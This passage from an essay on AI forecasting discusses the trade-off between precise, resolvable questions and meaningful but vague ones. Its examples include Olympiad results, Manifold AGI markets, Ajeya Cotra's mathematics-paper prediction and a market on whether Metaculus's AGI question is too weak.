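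This question counts learning by any means. To restrict it to native learning, the writer could add a final test with the notes, history and document store removed. A forecaster could reasonably give 70% to the original version and 15% to the restricted one, and readers would learn more about the forecaster's view from those two probabilities than from a single date for AGI.

The drawback is that somebody has to run the trial, which would take three months and the cooperation of three firms. If the question resolves no, the most likely reason might be that nobody tried. Olympiad questions avoid this because the contest takes place every year anyway, with new problems and professionals who can mark the answers. But a result that is easy to settle may not be very informative. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder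 than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The medal therefore provided little evidence about progress, because of bad luck with the problems.

Questions closer to what people care about tend to be vague. On Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a trader preferred the idea of a "drop-in remote worker" (an AI that a firm could take on like a new employee) to a Turing test. The trader accepted that there were no clear criteria and assumed the question would resolve as yes only once the answer was obvious to everyone. Waiting until then gives no warning, though it may be a sensible way to settle a bet. Vagueness also makes forecasts hard to compare. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten put the chance of an AI-created song reaching the charts anywhere from 80% to 5%, depending on how much of the work people were allowed to do.

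Even a forecast about a concrete event can turn out to be vague. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of results that summer, she decided the prediction had clearly failed, but when she scored it in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

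One way to handle the trade-off is to ask a precise question, then a second one about whether the first measured the right thing. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a second question of this kind. Its creator worries that a rigid model that can't develop new capabilities for itself could pass all four of Metaculus's tests. When the Metaculus question resolves, the creator will decide whether the winning system deserves to be called AGI. The market gave a 76% chance that the creator will decide it doesn't, although only seven people had traded.
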